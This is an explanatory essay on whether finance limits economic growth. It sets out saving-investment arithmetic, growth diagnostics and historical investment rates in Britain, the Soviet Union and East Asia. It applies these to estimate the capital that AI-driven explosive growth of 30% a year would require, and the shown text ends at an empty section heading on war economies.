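# Financing growth takeoffs, from the Dutch and English financial revolutions to an AI growth explosion

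## What it means for finance to limit growth

Economic growth needs capital, such as machines, buildings, ships, roads and, lately, the computer chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). Somebody has to pay for these things before they earn anything. Finance is the set of arrangements through which people with money to spare pay for capital that other people will use. It limits growth when worthwhile projects go unbuilt because these arrangements work badly or because there is too little money to spare.

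Historians disagree about how often finance has limited growth. The best-known cases are Holland around 1600 and England after 1688. Each went through a financial revolution, in which new institutions made borrowing and selling shares cheaper and allowed both on a larger scale. The dispute also matters for forecasts, because some economists expect AI to raise world growth to 30% a year or more, and growth that fast would probably take more investment than any peacetime economy has sustained.

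### Saving, capital and depreciation

Suppose a family runs a bakery with ovens, a van and fittings worth $300,000. After paying for flour and power, it earns $100,000 a year. The $300,000 is its capital stock and the $100,000 is its yearly output. Dividing the first by the second gives a capital–output ratio of 3. If the family spends $80,000 on living and puts $20,000 into new equipment, its saving rate, the share of income it does not consume, is 20%. Its investment rate is also 20%, because all of its saving goes into new equipment.

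But equipment wears out. If the family loses a twentieth of it each year (a depreciation rate of 5%), then $15,000 of the $20,000 only replaces what was lost. The gross investment rate is 20%, but the net rate is 5%, and the capital stock grows by $5,000, or about 1.7%. If income rises in step with equipment, it also grows by 1.7%. To increase its equipment by 30% in one year, the family would have to spend $105,000, which is more than it earns. It would need to spend a smaller share of its income if its ovens yielded more bread per dollar, and a larger share if they wore out faster.

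One way round this is to use other people's savings. With debt, a bank lends the family $50,000 for a second oven and collects interest whether or not the bread sells. With shares, the family sells a quarter of the business, and the buyers take a quarter of the profits and bear a quarter of the losses. A firm that divides its capital among many owners in this way is a joint-stock company. Lenders usually want the owners to have put in a substantial amount of money (equity), because the owners bear losses first. A business that cannot sell shares may therefore be unable to borrow either.

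A neighbour who buys into the bakery may also worry about needing cash next year, when the money is tied up in an oven. In a secondary market, where holders resell existing shares and bonds, the neighbour can sell to another buyer without the bakery having to repay anything or give up its oven. People who each commit their savings for a few months can then together finance capital that lasts for decades.

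Financial intermediation is the movement of savings to investors through banks, funds and markets. Levine (2021), in *Finance, Growth, and Inequality*, divides it into five functions: finding out which projects deserve money, monitoring borrowers, spreading risk, pooling small savings into large sums, and making exchange easier. Building AI data centres requires all five. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion. Developers, infrastructure funds and private equity firms supply equity for such sites, while banks and private credit funds supply debt.

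The world as a whole cannot borrow from outside, so its saving rate equals its investment rate. A loan raises total investment only if it leads someone to consume less or produce more.

### Takeoffs and explosive growth

A takeoff is a lasting rise in an economy's growth rate, such as Britain's during the Industrial Revolution. Explosive growth is much faster. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it as occurring in any year when world output, adjusted for inflation, exceeds 130% of its previous annual peak. That is growth of more than 30%, about ten times the usual rate. Using the previous peak excludes years when output only recovers from a disaster.

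In an ordinary economy, investment can add machines but not people, so a bakery that keeps adding ovens for the same two bakers gains less from each one. If AI could do a worker's whole job, investment could add labour too. In the simplest model that Erdil and Besiroglu use, output depends on workers and capital, and saving pays for more of both. The number of AI workers grows each year by the saving devoted to them divided by the cost of one, minus those that wear out. Doubling both workers and capital doubles output, so the gains from investing do not fade, and a high enough saving rate with cheap enough AI workers gives explosive growth without any new inventions. If AI workers also do research, doubling inputs more than doubles output, and the growth rate rises. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) derives a related result: automation without capital accumulation gives only finite growth,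 as does capital accumulation without automation, but the two together can produce runaway growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, and they list regulation, land, energy and capital among the things that could prevent it. Tasks that AI cannot do could also prevent it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), earlier growth theory makes full automation the condition for explosive growth, because essential tasks that lag behind hold back everything else. For example, a bakery with instant ovens must still wait for its one human baker. If AI falls short of full automation, a shortage of human labor slows growth, however much savers are willing to lend.

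### Three limits that look alike

Finance limits growth most simply when people save too little in total. If they consume nearly everything they produce, banks cannot fund much investment. A single country can make up the shortfall with savings from abroad, but the world as a whole cannot. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) models how AI could affect this limit. Wages pay for part of today's saving, so automation that cuts wages can reduce the saving available to fund more automation. This danger ends at what the paper calls breakaway, when saving out of the income of machines and AI workers covers the whole cost of keeping automation going. Automating more tasks can help to pay for the next round even if it lowers output, because it shifts income to the owners of machines and AI workers, whose saving counts towards breakaway. The model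 assumes that a fixed share of each kind of income is saved, so it does not show how owners would respond to very high returns.

Savings can also be plentiful and still not reach good projects. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues trace such failures to lenders who lack the means to judge and reduce risk, to banks that are monopolistic, inefficient or themselves risky, and to borrowers with too little equity. The underlying problem is that the borrower knows more about the project than the lender does. They think even a large and sophisticated financial system can have these problems. Claims that the Dutch and English financial revolutions helped growth are mainly about this limit, since new kinds of shares and public debt could put existing wealth to use even if nobody saved more.

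Physical shortages differ from financial ones because money cannot quickly relieve them. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, describes data-centre developers waiting for grid connections, gas turbines, electricians and permits. Top electricians were earning $750,000 a year, and half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not started construction by October. Over a year or two, extra money mostly raises the price of the existing supply. Given more time, high pay draws in more electricians and high prices lead firms to build more turbine factories.

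Commentary on AI often fails to distinguish these. In early November, Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reported signs that capital was becoming scarce, on top of the shortages of chips and materials. OpenAI had cut the target for a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion. A large European bank was close to its limit on lending to the technology sector, and the rating agency S&P Global had lowered its outlook for Meta's credit. The bank's problem is intermediation, because it would be too exposed to one sector even if savings were plentiful. S&P was judging one company's cash flow and spending plans. OpenAI's shortfall could reflect scarce capital or investors' doubts about OpenAI. Bank of America's analysts, whom Ma also cites, thought capital was still ample for firms with good credit ratings, which is hard to reconcile with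 a general shortage of saving. In August, Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, had judged financing unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing power.

### Signs that finance is the binding constraint

Economists who study poor countries have worked hardest on telling such limits apart. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, advise governments to look for the binding constraint, the limit whose loosening would speed growth while loosening the others would do little. In their simple model, capital grows at the rate

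growth = σ × [r × (1 − τ) − ρ]

where *r* is the return on capital, τ the share of that return that taxes and other takings remove, ρ the cost of finance, and σ the readiness of households to put off consumption when waiting pays. Growth can be slow because *r* is low, because τ is high or because ρ is high. Poor infrastructure and other missing inputs work through *r*. Scarce saving and bad intermediation both work through ρ, so separating those two takes a further look at who receives the high interest: savers, or the banks in between.

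Hausmann and colleagues apply the method to Brazil and El Salvador around 2000. Both countries invested little, about 21% and 17% of output in the 1990s, and both had grown slowly despite large reforms. In 1998 Brazil paid some 12 percentage points above safe bonds to borrow abroad, and its overnight interest rate at home exceeded 30% after inflation. Its banks also kept a margin of 11.5%, against 3.7% in El Salvador, so Brazil seems to have suffered from both scarce saving and costly intermediation. When foreign money became easier to get, Brazil grew. El Salvador had a good credit rating and the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks had so much idle money that they lent to firms in neighboring countries. When Salvadorans abroad sent home much more money, families consumed it, and investment hardly changed. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that Brazil lacked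 funds and El Salvador lacked profitable projects. Bank credit to private borrowers was almost the same size in the two countries, so the quantity of lending alone would not have revealed the difference.

Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, uses supply and demand to diagnose whether finance limits growth. Low investment with high interest rates suggests that funds are scarce, while low investment with low rates suggests that projects are scarce. In practice, any of these signs can be misleading.

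Finance limits growth only if the next dollar invested would earn high returns, but an observer can measure returns only on capital that already exists. High measured returns therefore don't show on their own that finance is the limit. Bryant reports that SpaceX was renting out computing capacity at extraordinary prices. Investors may have been neglecting a very profitable opportunity, but it is equally possible that nobody could connect a new site to the grid, in which case more funding would have added little capacity.

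Borrowing costs rise when savings are scarce, but also when lenders come to fear default or governments borrow heavily. Low rates do not prove that credit is plentiful, because lenders may be rationing it. Under rationing, they refuse borrowers who are willing to pay the going rate, either because the law caps interest or because a higher rate would attract the most reckless applicants. A shortage of credit then leads lenders to turn more people away instead of raising rates.

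Refused loans are also ambiguous evidence that finance limits growth, because lenders are supposed to turn down bad projects. *The binding constraint on firms' growth in developing countries* uses World Bank surveys of firms from 2006 to 2010 and finds that access to finance is among the most binding obstacles, while most others matter much less. Cheston and colleagues, after more than a decade of country studies, are more cautious. They find it harder to disprove a finance constraint than to prove one, and think finance has often received more attention than it deserved. Their caution seems right for surveys, since a firm with a poor product will also report that it needs money.

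The evidence that comes closest to the definition of a binding constraint is faster growth when credit loosens. But lenders loosen credit when prospects improve, so the better prospects may be causing the growth. Even Brazil's record has this flaw, because one of the events that eased its access to foreign money was a rise in commodity prices, which would have helped a commodity exporter anyway. The most useful cases are those where credit changed for reasons unrelated to the borrowers.

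Rodrik adds two checks that suit history well. If finance is the binding constraint, activities that need a lot of it should be held back most, and people should try to do without it, for instance by funding growth only from their own profits. A defect that had been present for centuries does not by itself explain a sudden takeoff. The binding constraint can also change. The Dominican Republic grew fast for more than a decade after modest reforms, until its weak institutions led to a banking crisis. Finance might therefore play no part in starting a takeoff but still determine its pace later.

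### What each kind of evidence can show

Company records and bank ledgers list the lender, the amount and often the price of particular loans and shares. They are the best evidence of how an institution worked, but they mostly cover people who got money, and rejected applicants left fewer records. National accounts total investment and output for a whole country, so they can show whether investment rose before, alongside or after growth. For earlier centuries, these accounts are modern reconstructions with wide margins of error, and timing alone does not establish cause.

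Statistical studies compare many countries, regions or firms, and the better ones use changes in banking law or access to credit that did not depend on local economic prospects. They can estimate how much finance mattered on average, but only within the range of past experience, and world output has never grown at close to 30% a year. Only economic models can be used to study growth that fast. Economists can use them to calculate exactly what follows from an assumption, such as how much more people save when interest rates rise, but the results are only as reliable as the assumption. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves warn that such forecasts apply growth models outside the conditions in which economists have tested them.

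Interest rates and share prices reflect what investors will pay today for future income, so they may respond to an expected boom years before it happens. But they also respond to fear, fashion and central bank policy. The financing of AI data centres since 2023 is the most direct evidence about AI itself, because it shows lenders' decisions on actual projects. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the American build-out to average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. That would be a larger share of the economy than the country's canal, railway or electrification booms, but it is still modest by the standards of explosive growth.

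## How much investment explosive growth would need

The bakery's sums also work for the whole world. If capital and output grow at the same rate, replacing worn-out capital costs the depreciation rate times the capital stock each year, and expanding the stock costs the growth rate times the capital stock. Adding the two and dividing by output gives

gross investment rate = (growth rate + depreciation rate) × capital–output ratio

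This is bookkeeping, so it holds whatever causes the growth and whoever pays for it.

### Growth at today's capital–output ratio

A ratio of about 3 fits the world economy today. *GATE* (2025), which presents a model of AI and growth by the research group Epoch AI, puts world saving at about 27% of output and depreciation at about 6% a year. With growth of 3%, the identity gives a ratio of 27 ÷ (6 + 3), or 3. The paper itself gets 4.5 because it divides by depreciation alone, leaving out growth. For the United States in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu use $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output, a ratio of 3.5.

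The table gives the share of output that investment would take at this ratio and at two lower ones.

| Growth a year | Ratio 3, depreciation 5% | Ratio 1.5, depreciation 5% | Ratio 0.67, depreciation 5% | Ratio 0.67, depreciation 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 21% | 11% | 5% | 18% |
| 10% | 45% | 23% | 10% | 23% |
| 20% | 75% | 38% | 17% | 30% |
| 30% | 105% | 53% | 23% | 37% |

At a ratio of 3, growth of 2% a year requires investing 21% of output, which is an ordinary investment rate. Growth of 10% requires 45%, somewhat more than the 40% that, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, East Asian countries have saved. Growth of 30% requires 105%, which is impossible because the world cannot invest more than it produces. Even if nobody consumed anything, the economy would grow by only 28% a year.

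Banks and markets can raise output per dollar of capital by steering money to better projects, but better finance alone could hardly raise it enough for explosive growth. To reach 30% growth with 40% of output invested, the ratio of capital to output would have to fall from 3 to about 1.1. At the world's present investment rate, it would have to fall below 0.8. Either capital has to become far more productive or capital goods have to become far cheaper. Both changes lower the ratio in the same way. If the price of machines halves and each machine makes as much as before, the ratio halves.

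### AI workers as a capital good

The ratio is high today partly because investment cannot add workers, but AI that could do whole jobs would remove that limit. Erdil and Besiroglu summarise two earlier estimates of growth under such AI. In 2001 the economist Robin Hanson used a standard growth model in which machine intelligence is at first too expensive for most jobs and later does nearly all of them. Growth in the model rises from 4.3% a year to roughly the rate at which computing capacity improves, which Hanson put at 40%. In 2021 Tom Davidson, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy, argued that if capital could replace labor, growth could again lead to faster growth, as it had until birth rates fell around 1900. He tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

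Erdil and Besiroglu's simplest model shows most clearly how much investment would be necessary, because all of its long-run growth comes from investment and computer prices stay constant. Its formula for output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here *L* counts workers, human or AI, *K* is other capital such as buildings and machines, and *A* measures productivity. The exponents mean that 10% more workers raise output by about 7%, and 10% more of the other capital raises it by about 3%. People save a share *s* of output and spend a fraction *f* of that saving on AI workers, which cost *c* dollars each:

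yearly change in L = s × f × Y ÷ c − δL × L

yearly change in K = s × (1 − f) × Y − δK × K

The last term in each line is depreciation. In the long run growth is fastest when *f* is 0.7, so that AI workers make up 70% of the value of all capital. To find *A*, Erdil and Besiroglu put in the American figures for 2019, including 180 million workers. The growth rate then works out at

growth = 1,262 × s ÷ c^0.7 − average depreciation

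They first assume that depreciation is small enough to ignore. Growth then reaches 30% if an AI worker costs no more than s^(10/7) × $150,000, where s is the saving rate. That limit is $15,000 at a saving rate of 20% and about $40,000 at 40%.

They roughly estimate that an AI worker would also cost $15,000. They combine the price of AI chips in 2023 with Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain does the equivalent of a thousand trillion calculations a second, and assume that AI software would use computing power as efficiently as the brain does. A saving rate of 20%, normal for Western countries, is therefore just enough.

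At that cost, growth is 1.5 times the saving rate, so each dollar of capital yields $1.50 of output a year. That makes the capital–output ratio about 0.67, less than a quarter of today's. The ratio is this low because the model replaces buildings and machines with labor. On the model's best path, each $15,000 AI worker has only about $6,400 of other capital to work with and produces about $32,000 a year. An American worker in 2019 had about $390,000 of capital and produced $111,000. Equipment worth $6,400 per worker might be enough for a software firm, but it would be too little for a steelworks.

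How much this matters depends on how easily labor can replace equipment. The elasticity of substitution measures this, and is lower when replacement is harder. The model's formula fixes it at 1, but Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the American economy. A formula with those values, fitted to the same 2019 figures, gives a capital–output ratio between 0.84 and 1.9. With 5% depreciation, 30% growth would then require investing between 30% and 68% of output. A high-saving country could manage the low end of that range but not the high end, even though AI workers still cost only $15,000.

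All of this concerns sustained growth. Growth could be faster in the first years, because new AI workers could use existing buildings and machines. A fifth of American output in 2019 was $4 trillion, enough to buy about 270 million AI workers at $15,000 each, more than the entire American human workforce. By the model's formula, output would rise by almost 90% in a year. But chipmakers could not have supplied enough hardware. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million such workers. The same problem affects another of their arguments, in which sudden automation of nine-tenths of all tasks multiplies output a hundredfold. Output would rise that much only if the automated tasks were almost free, which would require building enough hardware first.

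### Wear, dearer workers and construction delays

AI chips do not last long. If all capital loses 25% of its value each year, as a chip with a four-year life roughly does, 30% growth requires investing 37% of output, compared with 23% at 5% depreciation. Buildings last longer than chips, and with 25% depreciation for AI workers and 5% for everything else, the figure is 33%. *GATE* uses a depreciation rate of 30% for computing hardware, citing a study of 18,688 chips in the Titan supercomputer that lasted 2.8 years on average before failing. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate in a footnote that with depreciation of about 30%, the saving rate would have to double to 40%.

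The cost of an AI worker matters even more. In the model, doubling it raises the capital–output ratio by about 60%.

| Cost of an AI worker | Capital–output ratio | Investment for 30% growth, depreciation 5% | Investment for 30% growth, depreciation 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 0.31 | 11% | 17% |
| $15,000 | 0.67 | 23% | 37% |
| $30,000 | 1.1 | 38% | 59% |
| $60,000 | 1.8 | 61% | 96% |
| $150,000 | 3.3 | 116% | 183% |

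The bottom row uses an estimate of the brain's computing power ten times Carlsmith's best guess. The ratio is then about what it is now, so AI workers lose their advantage as an investment. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that explosive growth would be unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. They also leave out robots. An industrial robot for spot welding cost about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, 30% growth would require investing 97% of output, even with 5% depreciation. But software might become more efficient than the brain, which would move the economy to a higher row of the table.

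The $15,000 figure looks too low for 2023, even on their own inputs. They price a chip and three years of electricity at $60,000, but then seem to count about three years of the chip's work as one year's. Correcting this raises the cost of an AI worker to about $37,000, or about $19,000 without electricity, which is a running cost and not capital. *GATE* assumes a lower speed for the same chip, Nvidia's H100, and its figures imply at least $30,000.

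Delays add to the bill. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu let spending turn into working capital gradually, with an average lag of a few years. Their equations amount to multiplying the necessary investment rate by

1 + growth rate × average delay in years

A two-year delay in completing investment projects raises the required saving rate by 60% at 30% growth, compared with only 4% at 2% growth, because faster growth ties up more money in unfinished projects relative to finished ones. At 30% growth, the required rate rises from 20% to 32%, or from 37% to 59% after allowing for chips that wear out quickly. If saving stays at 20%, growth drops from 30% to about 21%.

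A two-year delay is realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives about two years for building a gigawatt-scale data centre, and *GATE* cites 1.6 to 2.2 years for chip factories. Erdil and Besiroglu think such delays can safely be ignored because other uncertainties in the model are larger. Their appendix understates the effect, because it puts yearly output per dollar of capital at 2/3, while their main calculation gives 3/2. They are right that delays of this length would not prevent a great acceleration, but 60% more investment is a lot to finance, and the extra money pays for capital that isn't earning anything yet.

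### Hardware costs since 2023

Epoch AI finds that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 2.5 times as much performance at the end of 2025 as in early 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Erdil and Besiroglu had expected it to double every 2.5 years. Most of the gain came from new generations of chips. The price of an H100 fell only from $30,000 to $26,000, while its successor, the GB300, offered 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 bought at its 2025 price.

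Dividing the corrected 2023 costs of $19,000 and $30,000 by 2.5 gives $7,500 and $12,000 per AI worker. These figures exclude the building, power equipment and cooling that chips need. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion is computing hardware. Adding the other costs in that proportion raises the cost per AI worker to between $11,000 and $18,000, so the original $15,000 is a fair figure for hardware bought at the end of 2025. With 25% depreciation and no delays, 30% growth would need investment of between 29% and 41% of output.

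The cost of a gigawatt of data centre capacity is not falling. Foxconn puts it at $47 billion for the 2026 generation of Nvidia hardware (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). Further savings therefore have to come from more computing per gigawatt, which also makes older chips less valuable. If a dollar buys 49% more performance next year, this year's chips lose about a third of their value even if they all still work.

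These costs also hold only if buyers can expand their orders without driving up prices, which is doubtful at the scale explosive growth requires. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. Given *GATE*'s figure for the chip's speed and Carlsmith's best guess for the brain's, that is enough for about 1.5 million AI workers, less than 1% of the American workforce. Even if hardware is cheap, it remains uncertain whether software can do a person's job with a brain's worth of computing.

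### Letting a planner choose the investment rate

Erdil and Besiroglu fix the saving rate and calculate the growth that follows, while Epoch AI's GATE model calculates the saving rate as well. *GATE* describes an imaginary planner who runs the world economy for the benefit of a typical household. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner also divides computing power between training AI and running it. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks, and running it supplies "digital workers" for those tasks. Humans do the remaining tasks, which hold back output.

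The planner maximizes total well-being over time. Well-being next year counts for 5% less than it does now, and an extra dollar of consumption is worth less to a richer household. A computer starts from a guess at every year's choices and adjusts them until well-being stops improving. The planner therefore raises investment until the consumption people give up today is worth as much as the extra consumption it brings later.

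In the model, faster expansion makes investment more expensive, so part of the spending the planner chooses covers that extra cost. For ordinary capital, growing by 30% a year adds about 18% to the cost of investment. The increase is far larger for AI hardware because the supply chain for chips is hard to enlarge. On the default settings, expanding the stock by 30% in a year while replacing the 30% that wears out costs nearly five times as much as acquiring the same hardware slowly.

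In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the planner's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was still enormous, at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. It is this large because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI capture much of that, so reaching full automation sooner is worth a great deal. Growth in the model exceeds 20% a year when AI can do about 30% of tasks, and it reaches 30% when AI can do between 50% and 70%. On the default path, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely.

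Other variants of the model add assumptions meant to moderate its results. In one, the planner undervalues research, as a company would if competitors could copy its results. This barely changes investment in the first year. In another, the planner also thinks there is an even chance that AI will never manage more than 30% of tasks. With both changes, first-year investment falls from 24% of output to about 15%. If displaced workers also cannot move to other tasks, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, and it still becomes explosive around full automation.

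Actual spending is far below these levels. Epoch AI puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Potlogea and Ho cannot say for certain why the gap is so large. They suggest that companies capture only part of the benefits of AI, that investors fear regulation or heavy taxes, that nobody knows what robots will cost, and that people are slow to believe in drastic change. They do not mention financing, but the model could not have shown a financing problem. It has no banks, shares, loans or interest rates, no company in it can go bankrupt, and a planner directly moves a quarter of the world's output from one use to another.

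That omission matters most at the start. Epoch AI's launch post for the model, *GATE* (2025), notes that the huge investments come before AI produces much of value. The planner can wait because it knows, or has a good idea of, what automation will eventually yield. A real investor would have to persuade lenders and shareholders to wait too, and households would have to want to save that much even though they expected to become far richer. Epoch AI warns that the model's numbers are unreliable and are not its forecasts. The numbers are better evidence of how much investment could be worthwhile if AI can automate most work than of how much anyone would finance.

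## How high investment rates rose in past takeoffs

The planner in Epoch AI's model puts a quarter of the world's output into AI in the first year. In past takeoffs, investment rates rose by much less, usually over decades. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how much those increases mattered.

Lewis (1954), in *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour*, asked how a community that saves 4% or 5% of its national income comes to save 12% to 15%. He thought nobody could explain an industrial revolution without answering this, because he saw rapid capital accumulation as the central fact of development. He argued that saving rises when profits take a larger share of national income, and doubted that people simply become thriftier. Most of the saving that pays for new capital comes out of profits. Workers save very little, and the middle classes save mainly for old age and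 their children's education, money they later spend.

His model explains why that share would grow. A crowded, poor country has more people than its farms and petty trades need, so factory owners can keep hiring at a wage a little above what a farm provides. They reinvest part of their profits, hire more people and earn more profit. Wages stay flat until the surplus workers run out, so owners keep nearly all the gains from better machines. If they save half their profits, national saving is 5% of income when profits are 10% of income, and 15% when profits are 30%.

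By the same reasoning, owners who rely on profits alone cannot expand their capital faster than their rate of return. Faster growth requires outside money. Owners who earn 20% a year on their capital and reinvest half of that expand their capital by 10% a year. To expand it by 30% without outside money, they would need a return of at least 30%, even if they reinvested everything.

Rostow (1960) argued in *The Stages of Economic Growth* that investment may rise from about 5% of national income to 10% or more during a takeoff, and that a decade or two is enough to transform the economy. He dated Britain's takeoff to the two decades after 1783 and Japan's to the last quarter of the nineteenth century. He allowed that countries such as Canada and Argentina, which first had to build costly railways and other works, could invest more than 5% before taking off. This exception makes his theory harder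 to refute, but his dates for Britain are definite enough to test.

### Britain's investment rate from the 1760s to the 1860s

*Capital and Economic Growth in Britain, 1270-1870* (Broadberry and de Pleijt, 2021) compares its own estimates of domestic investment as a percentage of GDP with two earlier series, by the economic historians Charles Feinstein and N. F. R. Crafts.

| Decade | Broadberry and de Pleijt | Crafts | Feinstein |
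|---|---|---|---|
| 1760s | 3.3 | 4.0 | 8 |
| 1770s | 4.9 | 6.0 | 9 |
| 1780s | 4.8 | 7.0 | 12 |
| 1790s | 7.0 | 7.9 | 13 |
| 1800s | 6.3 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 1810s | 5.7 | 11.2 | 11 |
| 1820s | 4.9 | 11.7 | 12 |
| 1830s | 7.5 | – | 12 |
| 1840s | 10.5 | – | 12 |
| 1850s | 9.7 | – | 10 |
| 1860s | 10.2 | – | – |

None of the columns shows Rostow's doubling. Feinstein's rate was already 12% in the 1780s and was slightly lower twenty years later. Crafts's rate took about fifty years to double from its 1770s level. In the newest series, the rise from 5% to 10% took about seventy years, and most of it came after the 1820s.

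Growth was modest too. Broadberry and de Pleijt estimate that British output grew 1.1% a year from the 1690s to the 1830s and 2.3% a year from then to the 1860s. Part of that came from population growth. Broadberry (2024), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, estimates that output per person grew 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870, and thinks Britain pulled ahead of other countries largely because its economy seldom shrank. Earlier historians thought growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution. Antràs and Voth (2000), in *Productivity Growth During the English Industrial Revolution*, list successive estimates of output growth for 1801–1831, which fell from 2.7% a year (Feinstein) to 1.9% (Crafts and Knick Harley).

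These downward revisions also account for much of the disagreement in the table. Crafts divided Feinstein's investment figures by a new estimate of GDP, which grew more slowly to the same end point and so was larger at the start. This lowered the investment rate for the 1760s from 8% to 4% without any new evidence about investment. The choice of prices also matters, because Feinstein and Crafts valued everything at 1850s prices, while Broadberry and de Pleijt used the prices of each decade.

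### How historians build the figures

Nobody in 1780 recorded how much Britain invested. In *Capital Formation in Great Britain* (1978), Feinstein described many of his results as conjecture and claimed only to give broad orders of magnitude. He considered the evidence on manufacturing especially poor.

Broadberry and de Pleijt estimate investment sector by sector. For farms, they assume that landlords and tenants spent 4% of the rent on buildings and improvements before the Black Death, 6% after it, and between 7% and 14% from the 1760s to the 1860s. The two medieval shares come from a single bishopric's accounts for 1301–02 and 1409–10. For houses, they combine population, household size and the cost of a house in 1860. Better records survive for railways, turnpike roads and gasworks. For factories, they follow Feinstein in assuming that investment was proportional to the increase in industrial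 output.

They then connect investment with the capital stock by the perpetual inventory method:

capital this year = capital last year + investment − capital retired

They assume that buildings last 80 to 100 years and machinery 20 to 40. Feinstein called the scarcity of information on these lifetimes the method's Achilles heel.

Because the historians infer factory investment from the growth of output, their series cannot show whether factory owners invested before or after output grew. Determining whether capital led the Industrial Revolution requires evidence from particular firms and lenders.

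Feinstein and Thomas (2001), in *A Plea for Errors*, argue that historians should attach an explicit margin of error to every such series. The compiler grades each component, from firm figures with margins below 5% to conjectures with margins above 25%, which average about 40%. Each margin should have a 95% chance of containing the true value. Independent errors partly cancel when the components are added. For example, if wages of 800 are uncertain by 20% and profits of 200 by 40%, their total is uncertain by about 18% when the errors are independent and by 24% when they run in the same direction.

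They apply the method to industrial output, not investment. But if the British investment rates should be graded as conjecture, an estimate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from 3% to 7%, and an estimate of 10% could mean anywhere from 6% to 14%. The long rise in the newest series could then be real, but most changes from one decade to the next would mean little. Even at the top of these ranges, Britain's rates would be far below those that explosive growth would need.

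### What the extra capital did

To estimate how much capital contributed to growth, Broadberry and de Pleijt multiply the growth of capital by 0.4 and the growth of the workforce by 0.6, roughly each one's share of income. They attribute the remaining growth to greater efficiency. Between the 1690s and the 1830s, more capital per person accounts for less than a quarter of the growth in output per person. Between the 1830s and the 1860s, it accounts for about 60%, or half if capital includes houses and stocks of goods. Lewis's central fact therefore fits the railway age better than the early Industrial Revolution.

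Factories received a small share of investment. At constant prices, industry accounted for about 15% of fixed investment in the first decade of the nineteenth century, less than half as much as farming. In the 1860s its share was still only 22%, compared with 41% for transport and other services and 29% for houses.

The evidence supports Lewis's explanation of where saving comes from better than it supports Rostow's timing. Profits rose from about 17% of British GDP in 1770 to 31% in 1860, and domestic investment was around three-tenths of profits in both years. Domestic investment could therefore roughly double as a share of GDP without owners becoming thriftier. The rise in the profit share came mostly from a fall in the share going to land rents, while labor's share hardly changed. Lewis had expected such a shift to raise saving, because he thought landlords tended to spend their incomes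 on luxury.

### Forced saving in the Soviet Union

Lewis also observed that a state can accumulate capital faster than private owners, because it can tax peasants or force them to save as well as reinvesting profits. The Soviet Union did this from 1928. The government took over farming, squeezed consumption and directed resources into heavy industry. According to VoxEU's *Stalin and Soviet Industrialisation*, investment doubled as a share of GDP. The slides for *Was Stalin necessary for Russia's economic development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) report that output per person rose 80% in the twelve years to 1940, or about 5% a year. Pig iron production rose 4.5 times and electricity ninefold, and farming's share of the workforce fell from 74% to 54%.

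Stalin's economic policies caused enormous harm, including a famine. Cheremukhin and colleagues (2013) use a growth model to estimate that, between 1928 and 1940, the policies made people as much worse off as a 24% cut in their consumption would have. This estimate excludes political repression. According to VoxEU, much of the growth might have happened anyway.

High investment also produced less growth later on. According to the blog Nintil's summary of work by the economist William Easterly, the Soviet economy grew 2.4% a year from 1960 to 1989, rather than the 4.7% expected from its investment, schooling and starting income. A government that can force people to save may still be unable to choose good projects.

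### East Asia's record rates

The highest sustained peacetime investment rates have been in East Asia. Japan was investing more than 35% of its output around 1970, toward the end of almost two decades when its economy grew about 9% to 10% a year. Households saved heavily, firms retained much of their profit, and banks lent the savings to industry. South Korea raised investment from little more than a tenth of output in the early 1960s to nearly 40% by 1991, while its economy grew about 9% a year. For much of that time, its government controlled the banks and steered cheap credit to exporters.

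Singapore relied more on compulsory saving. Its investment rate rose from about a tenth of output in 1960 to more than 40% in the early 1980s, while growth averaged 8% to 9%. Workers and employers had to pay into a state-run fund for pensions and housing, and by 1984 their combined contributions came to half of wages. Foreign companies also supplied much of the capital. China's investment rate rose highest, to about 47% of output around 2011, after three decades of growth at roughly 10% a year. Its households and firms saved heavily, and state-owned banks paid depositors low interest and lent the money to companies and local governments.

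China's figures imply a capital–output ratio of about 3, the same as the world's today, so China grew three times as fast as the world economy largely by investing much more. It could also copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do. At China's peak investment rate, growth of 30% would require the capital–output ratio to fall to about 1.3.

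### How fast a war economy can shift resources

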